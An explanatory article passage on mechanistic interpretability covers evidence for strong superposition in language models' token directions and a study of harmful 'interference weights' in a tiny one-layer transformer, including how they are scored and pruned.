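In the strong case, the loss comes from interference, which grows with the squared overlap between feature directions. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with the m axes add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halves the loss, as long as the feature frequencies aren't too uneven.

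Liu and colleagues then measured the token directions in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). This exponent is much closer to the 1 that strong superposition predicts than to the value near 0 that weak superposition would predict, given that word frequencies have an α close to 1.

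Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this result shows that the tokens are spread fairly evenly, but not that their arrangement is especially good. Wider models usually also have more layers and neurons, which could themselves lower the loss. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements treat each token as a feature and cover only the output layer. They don't measure how many features the stream carries in the middle of the network.

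### Connections nobody needs

Packing many features into the residual stream also affects the weights between them. If one feature writes the direction w to the stream and another reads along the direction r, then r · w measures how strongly the first affects the second. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it. In a narrow stream, r and w usually overlap a little even if the two features are unrelated. Identifying every feature correctly would not remove these accidental connections.

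In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define interference weights as virtual weights through the residual stream that are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for these weights in a real but very small transformer, after Anthropic had studied them in a toy model in 2025.

The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions. The direct path from input tokens to output tokens has 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights, or about 16.8 million. The matrices that produce them have only about 2.1 million entries, so training cannot set each virtual weight separately, and some bad weights come with the good ones.

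The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone who read the weights from largest to smallest would start with a connection that can only make the model worse.

Turner and colleagues therefore score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

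½ E[Var_p(a)].

In this formula, a lists how much the weight adds to each token's score, p lists the model's probabilities for the tokens, and E is the average over the training text. If a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). The effectiveness is then 0.125 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.00005 for one with a probability of 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises the score of a token that the rest of the model makes very improbable.

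A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when researchers remove the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct test, but averaging over enough tokens takes a lot of compute, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. The largest weights are sometimes helpful, though, such as those of a feature for Chinese text, which promote parts of Chinese characters.

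To study the whole model, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. Writing out every virtual weight expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1 percent, which is close to the original number of parameters, made the model much worse.

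The "utions" example is convincing because it involves only tokens, so a faulty dictionary cannot be the cause. But the model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. More training might have weakened some of the harmful weights, though it couldn't have adjusted them all independently.

Interference weights are only part of the reason the weights are hard to read. In a random sample, 48 percent of the virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, so even a perfect filter would leave tens of millions to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would need far fewer weights if it were described with a better set of features, such as one that grouped tokens by language or part of speech. Many separate weights between individual tokens could then be replaced by one connection between two groups.
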